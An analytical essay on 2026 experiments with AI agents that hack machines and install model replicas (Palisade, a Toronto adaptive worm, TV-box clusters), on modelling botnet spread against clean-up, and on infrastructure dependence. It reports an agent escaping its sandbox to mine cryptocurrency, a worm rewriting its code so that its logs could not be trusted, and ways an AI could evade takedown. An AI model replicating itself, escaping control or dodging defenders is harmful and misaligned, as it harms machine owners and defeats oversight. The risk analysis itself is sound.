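In May 2026 Palisade tested the steps of self-replication in sequence. Its agents had to break into a remote computer, install the software that runs a model, copy the weights across and start a replica, which then attacked the next machine. According to a summary on corsummit.netlify.app, Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81% of attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Qwen 3.6-27B, an open-weight model with 27 billion weights from the Chinese company Alibaba, each succeeded in 33%, according to the same summary.

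The same summary describes the models as copying their own weights, but only the Qwen models could have done so. An agent running on Claude or GPT-5.4 has no access to that model's secret weights, so the replicas it started were of an open-weight model. The 81% therefore measures how good Claude is at breaking in and installing another model. If Anthropic had switched Claude off, a weaker model would have remained on the hacked machines. Qwen's 33% is lower but closer to what people fear, because the model that did the hacking also ended up on the new machine.

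In one run, this small Qwen model spread from a computer in the United States to others in Canada, Finland and India, leaving a working copy in each country. The Decoder reports that successful transfers took about 50 minutes on average, that nobody had told the agent what weaknesses to look for, and that crossing a border was as easy for it as moving to a nearby machine. Borders would hinder the authorities much more, since they would need four governments to cooperate to seize the machines.

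An outside expert told Live Science that within 12 months the success rate of Anthropic's leading models on these tasks had risen from 6% to 81%, and that of OpenAI's from 0% to 33%. Size mattered less than age. An older Qwen model with 122 billion weights had a success rate of only 6–19%, well below that of the newer one with 27 billion.

A jump from 6% to 81% looks like a sudden new ability, but a fairly small gain in reliability can produce it. If a task has n steps and an agent gets each one right with probability r, then

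P(whole task) = rⁿ

Suppose that replication takes 50 steps. An agent that gets each step right 94.5% of the time will complete the task about 6% of the time, and one that gets each step right 99.6% of the time will complete it about 82% of the time. Real agents can correct some of their mistakes, so this is only a rough guide. The same arithmetic explains how a model can do well on each part of RepliBench and still almost never finish the whole sequence.

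The targets were easy. Live in the Future notes that they were web applications with unrepaired flaws, on machines that Palisade had equipped with suitable processors. It also drew a curve through the published success rates that reaches 95% in late 2026 or early 2027, but concedes that three points are too few for a reliable forecast. Even a 95% success rate would apply only to weak targets, because the agent could not use the same flaws against a company that repairs its software promptly.

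### A worm on a network of 33 machines

Palisade's agents attacked a handful of targets, while the Toronto-led worm, which devises a separate attack for each machine, had a whole network to spread through. In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues built an imitation company network of 33 virtual machines (software versions of separate computers) and planted at least one weakness in each. They released one copy of the worm and left it alone for seven days. They repeated this 15 times.

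On average the worm took full control of 23.1 machines and started a copy of itself on 20.4 of them, or 62% of the network. The longest chains ran to seven generations. (The paper also gives a figure of 73.8% for machines taken over, but this divides 23.1 by the 31.3 weaknesses that the worm had correctly identified. As a share of all 33 machines it is 70%.)

Single attempts usually failed. The worm made 954 of them over the 15 runs. It identified the right weakness in 785, took control in 346 and launched a copy in 306, so 32% of attempts succeeded from beginning to end. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic who writes a newsletter on AI research, arrived at a slightly higher figure for the same experiment. Clark, in *Import AI 467*, multiplied the success rates of the three stages:

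0.80 × 0.53 × 0.88 ≈ 0.37

The results differ because the first two rates are averages over machines, so a machine that resisted 40 attempts counts 40 times in the 32% but only once in each average. Clark found the overall rate high enough to be concerning, but low enough that future models could improve on it.

The worm usually failed to take over a machine because of a mistake in the attack code, such as a misplaced quotation mark, rather than a bad plan. Other copies then tried the same machine, each with a fresh line of reasoning, until one got in. Because of these retries, a worm that fails two times out of three could still take over most of a network within a week.

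Guan and colleagues also gave three of the machines flaws that became public only in 2026, after the model's training had ended. The worm read public descriptions of these flaws and succeeded in 41 of 67 attempts. Its operators would therefore not have to retrain the model for each new flaw. The worm also rewrote its own code several times after a failure. The researchers could then no longer trust its logs, so they checked each machine directly.

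All of this ran on an open-weight model from 2025 that fits on one data-centre processor with 80 gigabytes of memory. Guan and colleagues point out that millions of processors of the two classes they used have shipped over the past four years. John Thickstun's objection that very few computers could host a leading model is still correct, but it does not apply to a model this small.

The researchers helped the worm in several ways. They wrote the tools that packaged its code and installed it on a new machine, because the model made too many errors when it tried to do this unaided. An attacker could write such tools too, but an AI that escaped on its own would have to come up with them. In the main runs, the worm's model also ran on processors that the researchers provided. In a separate test, the worm installed its own model on a captured machine with a suitable processor in 22 of 32 attempts.

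The number of infected machines rose in a roughly straight line, not exponentially, and then levelled off as only the difficult ones remained. A network of 33 machines may be too small to show exponential growth, but either way the experiment provides no doubling time that could be applied to the internet.

### Fifteen TV boxes

The worm needed a processor that costs thousands of dollars. In their October 2026 post, Zhou and Freeman asked whether a model could run on hardware that almost nobody guards. They described three main experiments.

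The first concerned whether a useful model can run on such devices. Zhou and Freeman bought 15 unbranded Android TV boxes at about $55 each, connected them in a local network, and split a 26-billion-weight version of Google's Gemma 4 across them. Even at half a byte per weight, the model takes up 13 gigabytes, and no box had more than four. This worked, but it produced only 0.39 tokens (the fragments of text a model reads and writes) per second.

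In the second experiment, a Qwen model with 9 billion weights had to get a model running on unfamiliar hardware. It succeeded on eight of nine types, including small hobby computers, Macs and several kinds of data-centre processor. Zhou and Freeman then let each copy leave written notes for later copies about what had worked. The first generation succeeded in 45% of its attempts and later generations in 61–84%, Centrum.cz reports. The model's weights did not change, so a replicator could improve this way without the computing power that training requires.

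The third experiment tested the steps in sequence on a network of eight cloud computers that imitated Android devices, according to Tom's Hardware. An agent started on one computer and had to find the others, transfer files and get a model running on each. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, reached all eight in four of five trials and seven in the other. No other open-weight model that Zhou and Freeman tested could complete the sequence by itself. The smaller ones could get help from a larger model but did not use it well.

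GLM-5.2 was far too large to run on the imitation devices, so it ran on a separate server and installed Llama 3.1 8B, a much weaker model, on each target instead of copying itself. In a real attack of this kind, defenders could shut down the central server. Michael Bailey, a worm researcher at Georgia Tech, told Engadget that "self-replicating" was a misnomer for what the experiment had shown.

Breaking in was also trivial, since every machine had the open entry point that Gregory Kurtzer objected to. *Anthropic предупреждает* (2026), a Russian report on the post, explains that the researchers deliberately left out the hacking because earlier work had already shown that small models could do it. But small models do not succeed every time. If GLM-5.2 had gained control only as often as the Toronto worm, in 36% of attempts, its success rate per attempt would have been about 35% instead of 98%.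 GLM-5.2 is a stronger model and would probably have done better, but the difference shows how much the open entry points contributed. Zhou and Freeman acknowledge this by calling their result an "upper bound on real-world success", according to Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic Issues Warning Over Self-Replicating AI* (2026). Saxton's *A language model on the computer that runs my lights* (2026) also quotes them as writing, "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator".

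### How slowly a model runs on cheap devices

A day has 86,400 seconds, so the 15 boxes together can produce

0.39 × 86,400 ≈ 33,700 tokens a day

An agent uses tokens for every command it writes and for its reasoning between commands. A task that uses 100,000 tokens would take the boxes about three days. Zhou and Freeman estimate that the Gemma model would need 71–150 hours at this speed, or 100,000–210,000 tokens, to get a model running on a new device. The smaller Qwen model would need 28–51 hours.

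A group of 15 boxes would have to capture 15 more to make a second copy of the Gemma model. This would take more than six weeks if the group spent 71 hours working out how to break into each new box from scratch. But it would presumably save the commands that worked on the first box and run them on the others. It would then spread mostly like an ordinary worm, using the model only when it met something unfamiliar. Tom's Hardware considers such a hybrid more practical than a worm that reasons its way through every infection. The hybrid would spread faster, without needing a model on every device.

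Tom's Hardware also calculates that infecting two million devices would take about 6,300 years of an agent's time, even at 28 hours per device. But the copies would work simultaneously. Anthropic thinks two million devices could hold about 133,000 copies, and that many would finish in 17 days if they shared the work.

Extra copies help much less with a single difficult problem. If a problem takes 100,000 tokens of reasoning and each step depends on the one before, it will take three days on these machines however many other copies exist. A security team that changes its passwords daily would change them three times before the copy finished. Copies working in parallel can try thousands of approaches, which helps with guessing passwords but less with planning a complicated operation while defenders respond.

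The 0.39 tokens a second may also be too high. The test boxes shared a fast local network, whereas hijacked boxes would be in different homes and would wait longer for each other's results. They would also go offline when people unplugged them. If each box were available 95% of the time, all 15 would be available together only 46% of the time (0.95¹⁵ ≈ 0.46). Spare boxes would help, but the AI could then run fewer copies.

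A worm could avoid these delays by using a model small enough to run on one device, but models of that size make basic mistakes. Saxton put a model with a billion weights on the cheap computer that controls the lights in his house and gave it a list of three devices it was allowed to switch. It followed his rules at first, but then sent a command to turn on a garage light that was not on the list and did not exist. This was one evening's test of an old model, but a worm using a small model might make up passwords or files in the same way.

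### Better hardware than a TV box

A gaming computer is a far more useful host. Botmonster Tech's *Can Inkling 2 Mini replace Qwen 27B for local coding?* (2026) reports that a new open-weight model, also with 26 billion weights, writes about 200 tokens a second on two older gaming graphics cards. At that speed, roughly 500 times that of the TV boxes, a task of 100,000 tokens would take a little over eight minutes. But gaming computers are less common than cheap connected devices, and their owners watch them more closely. An owner whose graphics cards run at full power all night will probably notice the noise, the heat or the electricity bill.

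Zhou and Freeman also allow that replication could start somewhere other than household devices. Cybernews quotes their post on a model skilled at hacking that "breaches datacenters at a high pace" and one that "scams people for compute credits". Palisade's run across four countries resembles the first on a tiny scale. At 50 minutes a jump, an agent that kept finding suitable machines could make 28 jumps in a day, while the Gemma model on its TV boxes would still be working on its first new device. But computers with powerful processors are expensive to leave idle, so their owners usually know what is running on them.

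An agent could also rent its hardware, as Anthony Aguirre imagines. The identity checks that stopped models in RepliBench are an obstacle, but not every seller requires them. *personality self replicators*, the Alignment Forum essay on agents that copy their instructions instead of their weights, discusses Moltbunker, a service that claimed it would host agents outside anyone's direct control. The essay describes Moltbunker as probably a cryptocurrency scam, but considers it plausible that somebody will launch a working service like it within a year. An agent would then need only money to rent hardware. Live Science mentions an experimental agent that, according to scientists linked to Alibaba, left its test environment in 2025 and mined cryptocurrency on someone else's processors without permission. The agent did not use the proceeds to rent hardware.

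### What the experiments left out

The table sets the main experiments side by side. The third column shows that only some of them involved a model that installed itself.

| Experiment | Model that did the work | Model that ended up on the targets | Result | Targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Palisade, leading models | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 | An open-weight model | 81% and 33% of attempts | Unrepaired web software, powerful processors |
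| Palisade, small model | Qwen 3.6-27B | The same model | 33% of attempts | As above |
| Guan and colleagues, main runs | An open-weight model from 2025, on a shared pool | None; the worm's program only | 20.4 of 33 machines in a week | All vulnerable, no active defences |
| Guan and colleagues, separate test | The same model | The same model | 22 of 32 attempts | Machines with suitable processors |
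| Zhou and Freeman, imitation devices | GLM-5.2, on a separate server | Llama 3.1 8B | 39 of 40 machine visits | Entry points left open |

The experiment with the small Qwen model and the separate Toronto test come closest to real self-replication. Both showed that a model can put a working copy of itself on another machine, but both used powerful processors that the researchers had supplied. Nobody has publicly shown a model copying itself between real household devices.

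The experiments also left out most of what makes a real network hard to live on. In the Toronto network every machine had a weakness. On the internet, a worm has to find the vulnerable machines among many others. Let a be the number of machines that a copy attacks before someone removes it, v the share of them that have a weakness it could use, and s its success rate on those. The average number of new copies that each copy makes is then

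R = a × v × s

The infection grows only if R is greater than 1. With v = 1 and s = 0.32, as in the Toronto experiment, a copy has to attack just over three machines in its lifetime. If only one machine in a hundred were vulnerable, it would have to attack more than 300. In each Toronto run, a group that eventually numbered about 20 copies made about 64 attempts in a week, only a few per copy. At that pace, a copy would need to survive for many months to attack 300 machines. Moving on quickly from machines that looked secure would shorten the time considerably, but the experiment did not test how well a copy can tell which machines are secure.

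Guan and colleagues installed no antivirus programs, firewalls or other active defences, and they gave the worm no means of hiding. They say the worm has no single point of failure, because copies that survive a clean-up could reinfect the cleaned machines. Its design makes this plausible, but they did not test it by removing copies. Real defenders do remove malware, and according to Anthropic, internet providers cleared the Mirai botnet from 92% of infected networks in 14 days. How quickly they could clear an AI worm matters as much as how quickly it spreads.

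The longest of these runs lasted a week. To run on other people's machines for months, a model would have to survive restarts, software updates and owners who replace their equipment. RepliBench included tasks on staying in place for a long time, and the models of 2025 were weak at them. The replication experiments of 2026 mostly measured how often a copy starts, and most count a copy as a success even if it disappears the next morning, so they provide little evidence of how long copies last.

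Some of these omissions make the danger look smaller than it is. The Toronto researchers deliberately withheld improvements that would have helped their worm hide, but a criminal would include them. They also used a model from 2025, although stronger ones were already available. An attacker could combine a newer model with conventional attack code and a list of stolen passwords, but no published experiment has measured how well that would work.

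### Whether small models will catch up by the end of 2026

Zhou and Freeman forecast that small models will match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026. The forecast assumes that models with up to 30 billion weights keep improving at their historical rate, as measured by the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score for general ability. It also assumes that a small model with the same score as GLM-5.2 would be equally good at replication. This is a reasonable first guess, but models with the same score can have different strengths, and replication depends heavily on getting a long series of commands right.

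CAISI, the US government centre that evaluates AI models, found GLM-5.2 roughly level with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from December 2025 in general ability and with Claude Opus 4.6 in hacking. Opus 4.6 is the model that succeeded in 81% of Palisade's attempts. If the forecast is right, by the end of the year anyone with a good gaming computer could run a model about as capable as the best commercial ones were the previous winter.

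When Zhou and Freeman made their forecast, models below their limit of 30 billion weights could already replicate some of the time on good hardware with weak security. Qwen 3.6-27B completed Palisade's whole sequence, including the break-in, in a third of its attempts in May. This doesn't contradict the forecast, because Palisade's targets had powerful processors, while Zhou and Freeman wanted a model that could cope with cheap and unfamiliar devices.

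Small models kept improving through the autumn. Qwen3.8-27B was out by late November, and Inkling 2 Mini, the fast model in the gaming-card test, beat it on most published coding tests. But Botmonster Tech also reports that the first independent test on real programming work ranked Inkling below Qwen, because Inkling read the code and then did not change any files. It scored well on short tests but did not reliably finish a job. A model that forgets one step fails to copy itself, and the same weakness kept small models from completing Anthropic's sequence in October.

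These results measure coding rather than replication, so with a month left they neither confirmed nor refuted the forecast. Chris Canal expects it around the summer of 2027, only a few months later. That difference matters less than the obstacles that would remain even if Anthropic were right about the date. A small model that matched GLM-5.2 would probably spread through eight imitation devices with their entry points open. But it would still have to break into real devices, and on a set of TV boxes it would produce only about 33,700 tokens a day.

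## Whether infected machines can be cleaned faster than an AI spreads

A worm that takes days to double spreads slowly compared with older worms, but owners of TV boxes and cameras are also slow to clean them, and many never learn that a device is infected. The infection grows if the worm reaches new devices faster than people clean infected ones.

### Spread rate and clearance rate

The simplest model has one equation:

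dN/dt = (b − r)N

N is the number of infected machines. The spread rate b is the number of new infections that each infected machine causes per day, and the clearance rate r is the share of infected machines that people clean per day. Unlike the earlier model of living with an infection, this one sets no limit on the number of targets, so it suits the early stage, when vulnerable devices are plentiful. If N₀ machines are infected at the start, the number after t days is

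N(t) = N₀ × e^((b − r)t)

The population shrinks only if r exceeds b.

Zhou and Freeman said only that the doubling time would be "days". A doubling time of four days, chosen here for illustration, gives b = ln 2 / 4 = 0.173 a day. For the clearance rate, they pointed to Mirai, the botnet of routers and cameras. As NDTV reports their figures, quarantining infected homes cleared 92% of Mirai infections in 14 days, compared with 74% when nobody notified the customers. To turn these into daily rates, take the share still infected after 14 days:

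r = −ln(0.08) / 14 = 0.180 with quarantine

r = −ln(0.26) / 14 = 0.096 without it

Starting from 1,000 machines, about 650 are infected after 60 days in the first case and about 102,000 in the second.

The margin in the first case is thin. A population that doubles every four days grows 11.3-fold in 14 days, so defenders have to clear 91.2% of infections to keep the number steady. If it doubles every two days, it grows 128-fold and they have to clear 99.2%, so neither of the Mirai rates would be enough.

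| Doubling time without any cleaning | Infected after 60 days, with quarantine | Infected after 60 days, without quarantine |
|---|---|---|
| 8 days | About 4 | About 560 |
| 4 days | About 650 | About 102,000 |
| 2 days | About 21 million | About 3.3 billion |

The last figure is not a realistic forecast, because a worm would run out of vulnerable devices long before it reached 3.3 billion.

### The experiment behind the Mirai figures

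The percentages come from Çetin, Gañán and colleagues (2019), in *Cleaning Up the Internet of Evil Things*. They worked with a European internet provider with several million customers. Between November 2017 and April 2018, they randomly assigned customers with Mirai infections to three groups. The provider quarantined 40 customers, emailed 40, and left 43 alone for 14 days.

A quarantined customer could reach only 41 approved websites, including webmail, online banking and sources of clean-up tools. Any other web address led to a page that explained the infection and how to remove it. Customers could usually restore their own connection by filling in a form about what they had done.

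After 14 days, 92% of the quarantined customers were free of Mirai, compared with 77% of those who got an email and 74% of those who heard nothing. The quarantine made the difference, since the emails had no measurable effect. Many of the customers interviewed didn't remember getting an email, whereas quarantined customers would notice that their internet connection had stopped working.

These groups are small for a calculation with such a thin margin. In a group of 40, 92% is 37 people. If one of those 37 had stayed infected, the clearance rate would have been 0.164 instead of 0.180, and the 1,000 machines in the example would have grown to about 1,700.

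A larger problem is that a provider can quarantine only the infections it knows about. This one relied on a daily list from the Shadowserver Foundation, a nonprofit that tracks hijacked machines. On a typical day the list included only about a tenth of the infected addresses that Çetin and colleagues could see by monitoring unused parts of the internet for Mirai's probes. If providers quarantine a share q of infections, and the rest disappear at the slower rate, then roughly

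r = 0.096 + 0.084q

When q is 10%, r is only about 0.105, and 1,000 machines become more than 60,000 in 60 days. If infections doubled every four days, providers would have to find and quarantine about 92% of all infections to stop the growth. By coincidence, the share of quarantined customers who got rid of Mirai was also 92%.

Providers also have little to gain from quarantining their customers. Çetin and colleagues report that only a fraction of providers do it. About half of the quarantined customers called the help desk, which costs the provider money, and a few threatened to leave. Some customers ran small businesses from home and lost income. The researchers suggest that governments may have to make providers partly liable for infections on their networks.

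Internet providers have a stronger reason to act against a botnet when it disrupts their service. KrebsOnSecurity's *Aisuru Botnet Shifts from DDoS to Residential Proxies* (2025) describes how Aisuru, a botnet of routers and cameras, sent so much attack traffic that it slowed the connections of uninfected customers and made some providers' equipment fail. An AI that used hijacked devices mainly for computation would cause providers far less trouble, so it might stay connected longer.

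### What the simple model leaves out

The real clearance rate falls over time rather than staying constant. Half of the quarantined customers were free of Mirai within 26 hours, and 88% within five days. Over the next nine days the figure rose only to 92%, a clearance rate of about 0.045 a day among those still infected. Fast early clearance helps defenders more than the model suggests, because many devices would be clean before they had infected another one. But a few infected devices would stay online for weeks, and the worm could spread again from them.

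Mirai was also unusually easy to remove, because it ran only in a device's temporary memory. When Çetin and colleagues infected seven devices in a laboratory and restarted them, Mirai stopped running on all seven. Restarts probably explain much of why 74% of infections disappeared in the group that received no notice. About 37% of that group's infections disappeared from the researchers' most detailed data within an hour, perhaps because people had switched off the devices. Among the provider's business customers, who probably restart their equipment less often, only 58% of infections disappeared in 14 days without notice. That gives r = 0.062, low enough for any worm with a doubling time shorter than 11 days to grow.

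An AI that saved itself to a device's permanent storage and started whenever the device did would survive a restart. Ordinary malware has done this on personal computers for decades, and the first examples on household devices had appeared by 2018. Çetin and colleagues expected cleanup rates to fall as a result.

Restarting a device doesn't repair the weakness that let the worm in. When the researchers reconnected their seven devices to the internet, a router caught Mirai again in less than two minutes on average, and only a camera stayed clean for two days. Yet of 97 customers whom the provider had quarantined in an earlier part of the study, only five showed signs of Mirai in the following five months. Some had changed passwords or unplugged the device for good, but that can't explain why infections also didn't return in the group that received no notice. The researchers say they have no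 good explanation. If a third of cleaned devices caught an AI worm again immediately, the clearance rate with quarantine would fall from 0.180 to 0.120.

By contrast, the model's assumption of unlimited targets makes the worm look more dangerous than it is. Bursztein reports in *Inside the infamous Mirai IoT Botnet* that Mirai started from a single machine in August 2016 and at first doubled every 76 minutes. At that pace it would have infected about 500,000 devices by the end of the first day. It infected about 65,000, so its growth had already slowed.

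### How real botnets have fared

The Mirai botnet at first spread too fast for any clean-up to keep pace. Its early doubling time implies that each infected device was infecting others at a rate of about 13 a day, more than 70 times the clearance rate that quarantine later achieved. The botnet peaked at just over 600,000 devices.

Mirai persisted even though individual infections were short. In their experiment of 2017 and 2018, Çetin and colleagues found that half of the devices in the group that was not notified were clean within three days, but the overall number of infections stayed roughly constant because new infections replaced old ones about as fast as people removed them. *Can ISPs help mitigate IoT malware?*, a later study using more than four years of data, still counts Mirai's variants among the dominant types of malware on IoT devices.

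Conficker, a worm that began infecting Windows computers in 2008, was harder to remove than Mirai because it survived restarts. Çetin and colleagues cite a 2015 study of the clean-up after six years, which found that national campaigns against botnets had no clear effect on Conficker. Even if people had cleaned 90% of the infected computers in those six years, the clearance rate would have averaged about 0.001 a day, roughly a hundredth of the rate at which Mirai infections disappeared without any help. An AI worm could last for years on machines that nobody maintains without being very sophisticated.

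Authorities can act faster when a botnet depends on central servers. On 19 March 2026 the United States, Canada and Germany acted against four botnets, Aisuru, Kimwolf, JackSkid and Mossad, which together had infected more than three million devices. KrebsOnSecurity's *Feds Disrupt IoT Botnets Behind Huge DDoS Attacks* (2026) reports that American investigators seized web domains and virtual servers, while Canadian and German authorities targeted the botnets' suspected operators. Nearly two dozen technology companies helped. One of them, Lumen, had cut off traffic to hundreds of the control servers, according to The Hacker News' *DoJ Disrupts 3 Million-Device IoT Botnets* (2026).

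The Justice Department's statement, reprinted in Alaska Native News as *Authorities disrupt world’s largest IoT DDoS botnets for attacks targeting victims worldwide*, says this operation aimed to cut the botnets' communications, which would prevent new infections and limit further attacks. It didn't clean the three million devices. In the model's terms, it lowered b but did little to raise r, so the devices remained available to the next attacker.

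In January the security company Synthient published the weakness that had let the Kimwolf botnet spread quickly to devices behind home routers, which normally shield them from the internet. KrebsOnSecurity reports that this slowed Kimwolf somewhat, but that several other botnets then copied its method and competed for the same devices. An AI worm would have to compete with them too, which might slow it down, though it could also take over devices that another botnet had already compromised.

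It is also hard to tell how well such an operation has worked, because nobody knows exactly how large a botnet is. Help Net Security's *Authorities disrupt four IoT botnets behind record DDoS attacks* (2026) gives an estimate of one to four million devices for Aisuru and Kimwolf. With that much uncertainty, a drop from four million infected devices to one million could mean that defenders cleaned three-quarters of them or that they used a different counting method.

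In November 2026 American authorities went further and removed malware from the infected machines themselves. *Justice Department strips malware blamed for US cyberattacks, seizes web domains* (Phillips, 2026) reports that they removed Gootloader from more than 100 servers. They blame Gootloader for ransomware attacks on at least 44 American victims. This raises the clearance rate, but there was less than one of these servers for every 20,000 devices in the March botnets, and household devices vary far more than servers do.

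### An intruder that adapts

Çetin and colleagues could identify devices infected with Mirai because all its probes shared an unusual technical feature that distinguished them from other traffic. An adaptive worm could change such features from one device to the next. Providers would then find a smaller share of infections, so the clearance rate would fall even if quarantine worked equally well on the infections they found.

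However, TechRadar's *AI model ‘self-replication’ is only months away, Anthropic says* describes a trade-off that favours defenders. Large transfers attract attention, so a worm that tries to avoid notice has to spread more slowly, which lowers b. If its doubling time grew beyond about seven days, the number of infected machines would fall even at the clearance rate Mirai had without quarantine. Hiding would help the worm only if it reduced the clearance rate by more than it reduced the spread rate.

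### A botnet with no central server

Seizing servers does not work against a botnet whose machines pass instructions directly to each other. Sality, a Russia-based botnet of this kind, survived for 23 years before authorities and security experts dismantled it in September 2026. *Dogged Russia-based botnet dismantled after 23-year run* (Kapko, 2026) attributes its long life to this structure. The case supports Anthropic's claim that an AI without a central point would be hard to shut down, but it also shows that a network without one can be dismantled.

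Defenders can sometimes join such a network with their own machines and feed the infected ones false addresses, so that they lose contact with each other. This makes an ordinary botnet nearly useless, because its devices stop receiving instructions. An AI could keep working on any infected device that held a full copy of it. Defenders could stop a copy shared across the 15 TV boxes by separating them. Arrests would not help if no person was controlling the AI.

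Some self-spreading AIs would still depend on a company that could cut off their access. TechRadar mentions a type that would steal people's login details for commercial AI services and run on those services instead of on hijacked hardware. It would have to steal accounts faster than the company cancelled them, just as an AI on hijacked hardware would have to infect devices faster than they were cleaned.

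### An AI in data centres

An AI that reached data centres could spread much faster, because their processors run models quickly. In Palisade's tests, a copy took about 50 minutes to break into another machine and start a new copy. If every copy kept finding suitable targets at that pace, the spread rate would be about 20 a day, and one copy would become about 4,000 in ten hours. To prevent this growth by cleaning machines gradually, defenders would have to remove the average copy within 72 minutes.

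The operator of a data centre can disconnect thousands of infected machines with one decision, so it would not have to clean them gradually. A home internet provider has to persuade thousands of customers to deal with a device that it can't identify. Success in a data centre depends mostly on how quickly the operator notices the infection. A delay like OpenAI's nine days in July would give an AI that doubled every 50 minutes time to spread to every vulnerable machine it could reach, although no experiment has shown that real data centres are as easy to enter as Palisade's test machines.

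Experience with Mirai is a poor guide to cleaning infected servers, because almost 88% of the infected addresses that Çetin and colleagues recorded worldwide belonged to home broadband providers and only 0.2% to companies that host servers. Nobody has run a comparable experiment on how quickly hosting companies remove an intruder that is spreading from machine to machine.

### Defenders with AI of their own

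Defenders can use AI too, and theirs would run on much better hardware than TV boxes. It could look for suspicious traffic, work out which device in a home is infected, and write instructions for that model. The Mirai experiment suggests that this would help. The provider could not tell customers which device was infected, and about a third of those in quarantine ran a virus scanner on their computer, which cannot remove Mirai from a camera. Customers who mentioned doing this took longer to get rid of Mirai.

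To keep a worm with a two-day doubling time from growing, defenders would need a clearance rate of 0.347 per day, almost twice what quarantine achieved. AI might provide part of the increase by finding infections sooner. But much of the delay comes from waiting for people to act, and greater intelligence would do little to shorten it. Someone has to decide to cut off a paying customer, and the customer has to unplug the device or change its password. Manufacturers have to release fixes for products they may no longer sell.

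A defensive AI could avoid some of these delays by breaking into infected devices and cleaning them without waiting for their owners. The Gootloader operation shows that authorities can remove malware directly from some machines. Doing this to millions of household devices would require legal authority in many countries, and a faulty repair could disable the devices. No published trial appears to have measured how much faster defenders with AI can clear a botnet, so there is no figure for r to compare with an AI worm's spread rate.

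## How far essential services depend on network connections

If clearing infected machines takes weeks, people will have to live with networks that are unreliable or switched off. How well they would manage depends on what each service uses its connections for. A pumping station can pump water without a connection, but a card terminal needs one to check a customer's balance.

### Three kinds of dependence

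Electricity companies use networks to open and close switches in substations many kilometres from the control room, and water companies start and stop pumps in the same way. The equipment can usually run without the network, so a worker on site can often operate it by hand. But an intruder who gets into the control system can also send commands to the equipment.

Other services need data from a distant computer or a check of somebody's identity. A nurse needs a test result, and a bank needs an account balance. If the server that checks passwords is down, staff may be unable to log in to a working computer. They can use paper records or a local copy of the data instead, but these become less accurate every day.

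Businesses also coordinate their supplies online. A supermarket's computers order more milk as customers buy it, and a haulage company's computers decide which lorry will carry it. When these systems fail, nobody may notice until stocks run low. Failures in the systems that organise staff can also take time to cause serious problems. In November 2026 Workday, whose software more than 11,500 organisations use to manage employees, was down from a Friday evening into Saturday. Many workers couldn't clock in or deal with payroll, according to Protos' *A bad week for critical infrastructure* (2026). A day's outage is a nuisance, but after a month without pay workers may stop coming to work.

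The table gives rough figures for what happens when a service loses its outside connections. Sites vary widely, and the last column assumes the electricity stays on unless noted.

| Service | What stops at once | What people can still do | For roughly how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Remote switching and monitoring | Send crews to run substations by hand | Weeks or more, if there are enough crews |
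| Water | Remote control of pumps, and alarms | Run pumps and treatment works on site | Weeks; about a day from storage tanks if the pumps lose power |
| Telecommunications | Calls and data on the failed network | Use rival networks, radio or satellite phones | As long as those last; a few hours at most mobile masts without power |
| Hospitals | Shared records, test results and referrals | Treat urgent cases with paper notes | Days, with fewer patients |
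| Payments | Bank transfers and most card checks | Use cash and some offline card payments | Days, until cash runs short |
| Air travel | Most departures | Land the aircraft already flying | Hours; after that, a small number of flights by telephone and paper |

### Running a power grid by hand

On 23 December 2015, hackers got into the control systems of three regional electricity companies in Ukraine and opened circuit breakers, the switches that disconnect parts of a grid. About 225,000 customers lost power. At one company, Kyivoblenergo, the attackers disconnected 30 substations for three hours, according to SANS and E-ISAC's *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016), a review for the North American electricity industry.

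The attackers had also prepared to slow the repair. They wiped workstations, corrupted the devices that carried commands to the breakers, and tampered with backup power supplies so they would fail during the recovery. Insurance Journal's *Hackers Caused Ukraine Outage with Malware & Remote Power Cut* (2016) describes how they flooded another of the companies' customer-service centre with calls so that customers couldn't report the outage. Workers drove to the substations and closed the breakers by hand. LMU's *OT Security Notes* (2026), a set of university lecture notes, says power was restored in one to six hours but the computer systems took months to recover fully. About two months after the attack, the US cybersecurity agency CISA reported that all the affected companies were still running under constraints.

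Manual operation takes a lot of people. One control room can monitor dozens of substations, but without it each substation may need somebody on site. A week has 168 hours, so keeping one post filled around the clock takes at least 4.2 people working 40 hours each. For Kyivoblenergo's 30 substations that would come to 126 people, not counting cover for holidays and illness. A company can find that many for a few days by stopping other work, but over several months it would have to train more.

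The Ukrainian crews also had two advantages. The attackers had left the heavy equipment intact, so the crews didn't have to replace any large transformers, which can take a year or more. The national transmission grid was also still running, so power was available as soon as the crews closed the breakers.

### Restarting a grid that has gone dead

Grid operators have to match generation to demand from second to second, and they use data links to monitor the grid and instruct power stations. Those links need electricity, and backup supplies are limited. Mobile masts typically have batteries for a few hours, and large telephone exchanges have generators with fuel for a few days. In a longer blackout, engineers can lose the communications they need to coordinate repairs, so many grid companies keep private telephone or radio networks with their own backup power.

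Engineers call the restart of a dead grid a black start. Most large power stations can't start without outside power, because their pumps, fans and controls need electricity. The operators first disconnect customers, then start a station, often a hydroelectric one, that needs only a battery or a small diesel generator to get going. They send its power along a line to a larger station and reconnect customers in small blocks. A common rule of thumb limits each block to about 5% of the capacity of the generators then running. With 100 megawatts running, that is 5 megawatts, or 2,500 homes using two kilowatts each. A larger block could slow the generators so much that safety devices disconnect them, and the operators would have to start again. Operators often restore several separate sections of the grid, called islands, at once. Before joining two islands, they have to match the voltages and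 the timing of the alternating currents.

On 28 April 2025 Spain and Portugal lost almost all their power within seconds. Operators had the main transmission grid running again by early the next morning, helped by lines from France and Morocco. A country whose neighbours had also lost power would have to restart its grid without that help. An AI that still had access to the grid's networks could make every step of the restart harder by sending false readings or cutting the links between the control room and the stations. The operators would then need telephones and instruments that it couldn't reach.

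Water companies depend on the same restart. Raised tanks often hold about a day's supply, which flows to homes without pumping. After that, the companies need electricity or fuel for their pumps, and within weeks they need deliveries of chemicals such as chlorine. Like electricity companies, they can run their sites by hand but need extra staff to do it.

### A telephone network that failed all at once

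At 4:58 a.m. on 8 July 2022, the Canadian company Rogers lost the core network that carried both its mobile and fixed-line traffic. More than 12 million customers lost service, and Interac, which handles many of Canada's electronic payments, lost its connections. The outage lasted until 7:00 the next morning, according to Xona Partners' *Assessment of Rogers Networks for Resiliency and Reliability* (2024), a review for the Canadian telecommunications regulator. CBC (2024) reports that customers also lost access to 911, the emergency number.

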